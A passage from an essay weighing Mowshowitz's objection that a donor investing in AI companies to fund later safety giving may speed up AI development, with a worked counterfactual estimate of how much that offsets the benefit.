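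Mowshowitz also objects that investing in AI may speed up the danger the donor wants to prevent. The size of this effect depends on what other investors would have done. When a donor buys existing shares from another investor, the company receives nothing directly, though a higher share price makes it easier for the company to raise money later. Suppose instead that she buys $100 million of new shares, and others would have bought $90 million of them anyway. AI development then receives an extra $10 million. If a dollar of AI development does a tenth as much harm as a dollar of safety work does good, the harm cancels the benefit of $1 million of safety work, or 1 percent of her investment.

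A loss this small would change the decision only if waiting and giving now were almost equally good. But if nobody else would have bought the shares, the harm would cancel out $10 million of safety work. An investor who backs a young AI company before others are interested is closer to this case than one who buys shares in a company that investors are competing to fund.
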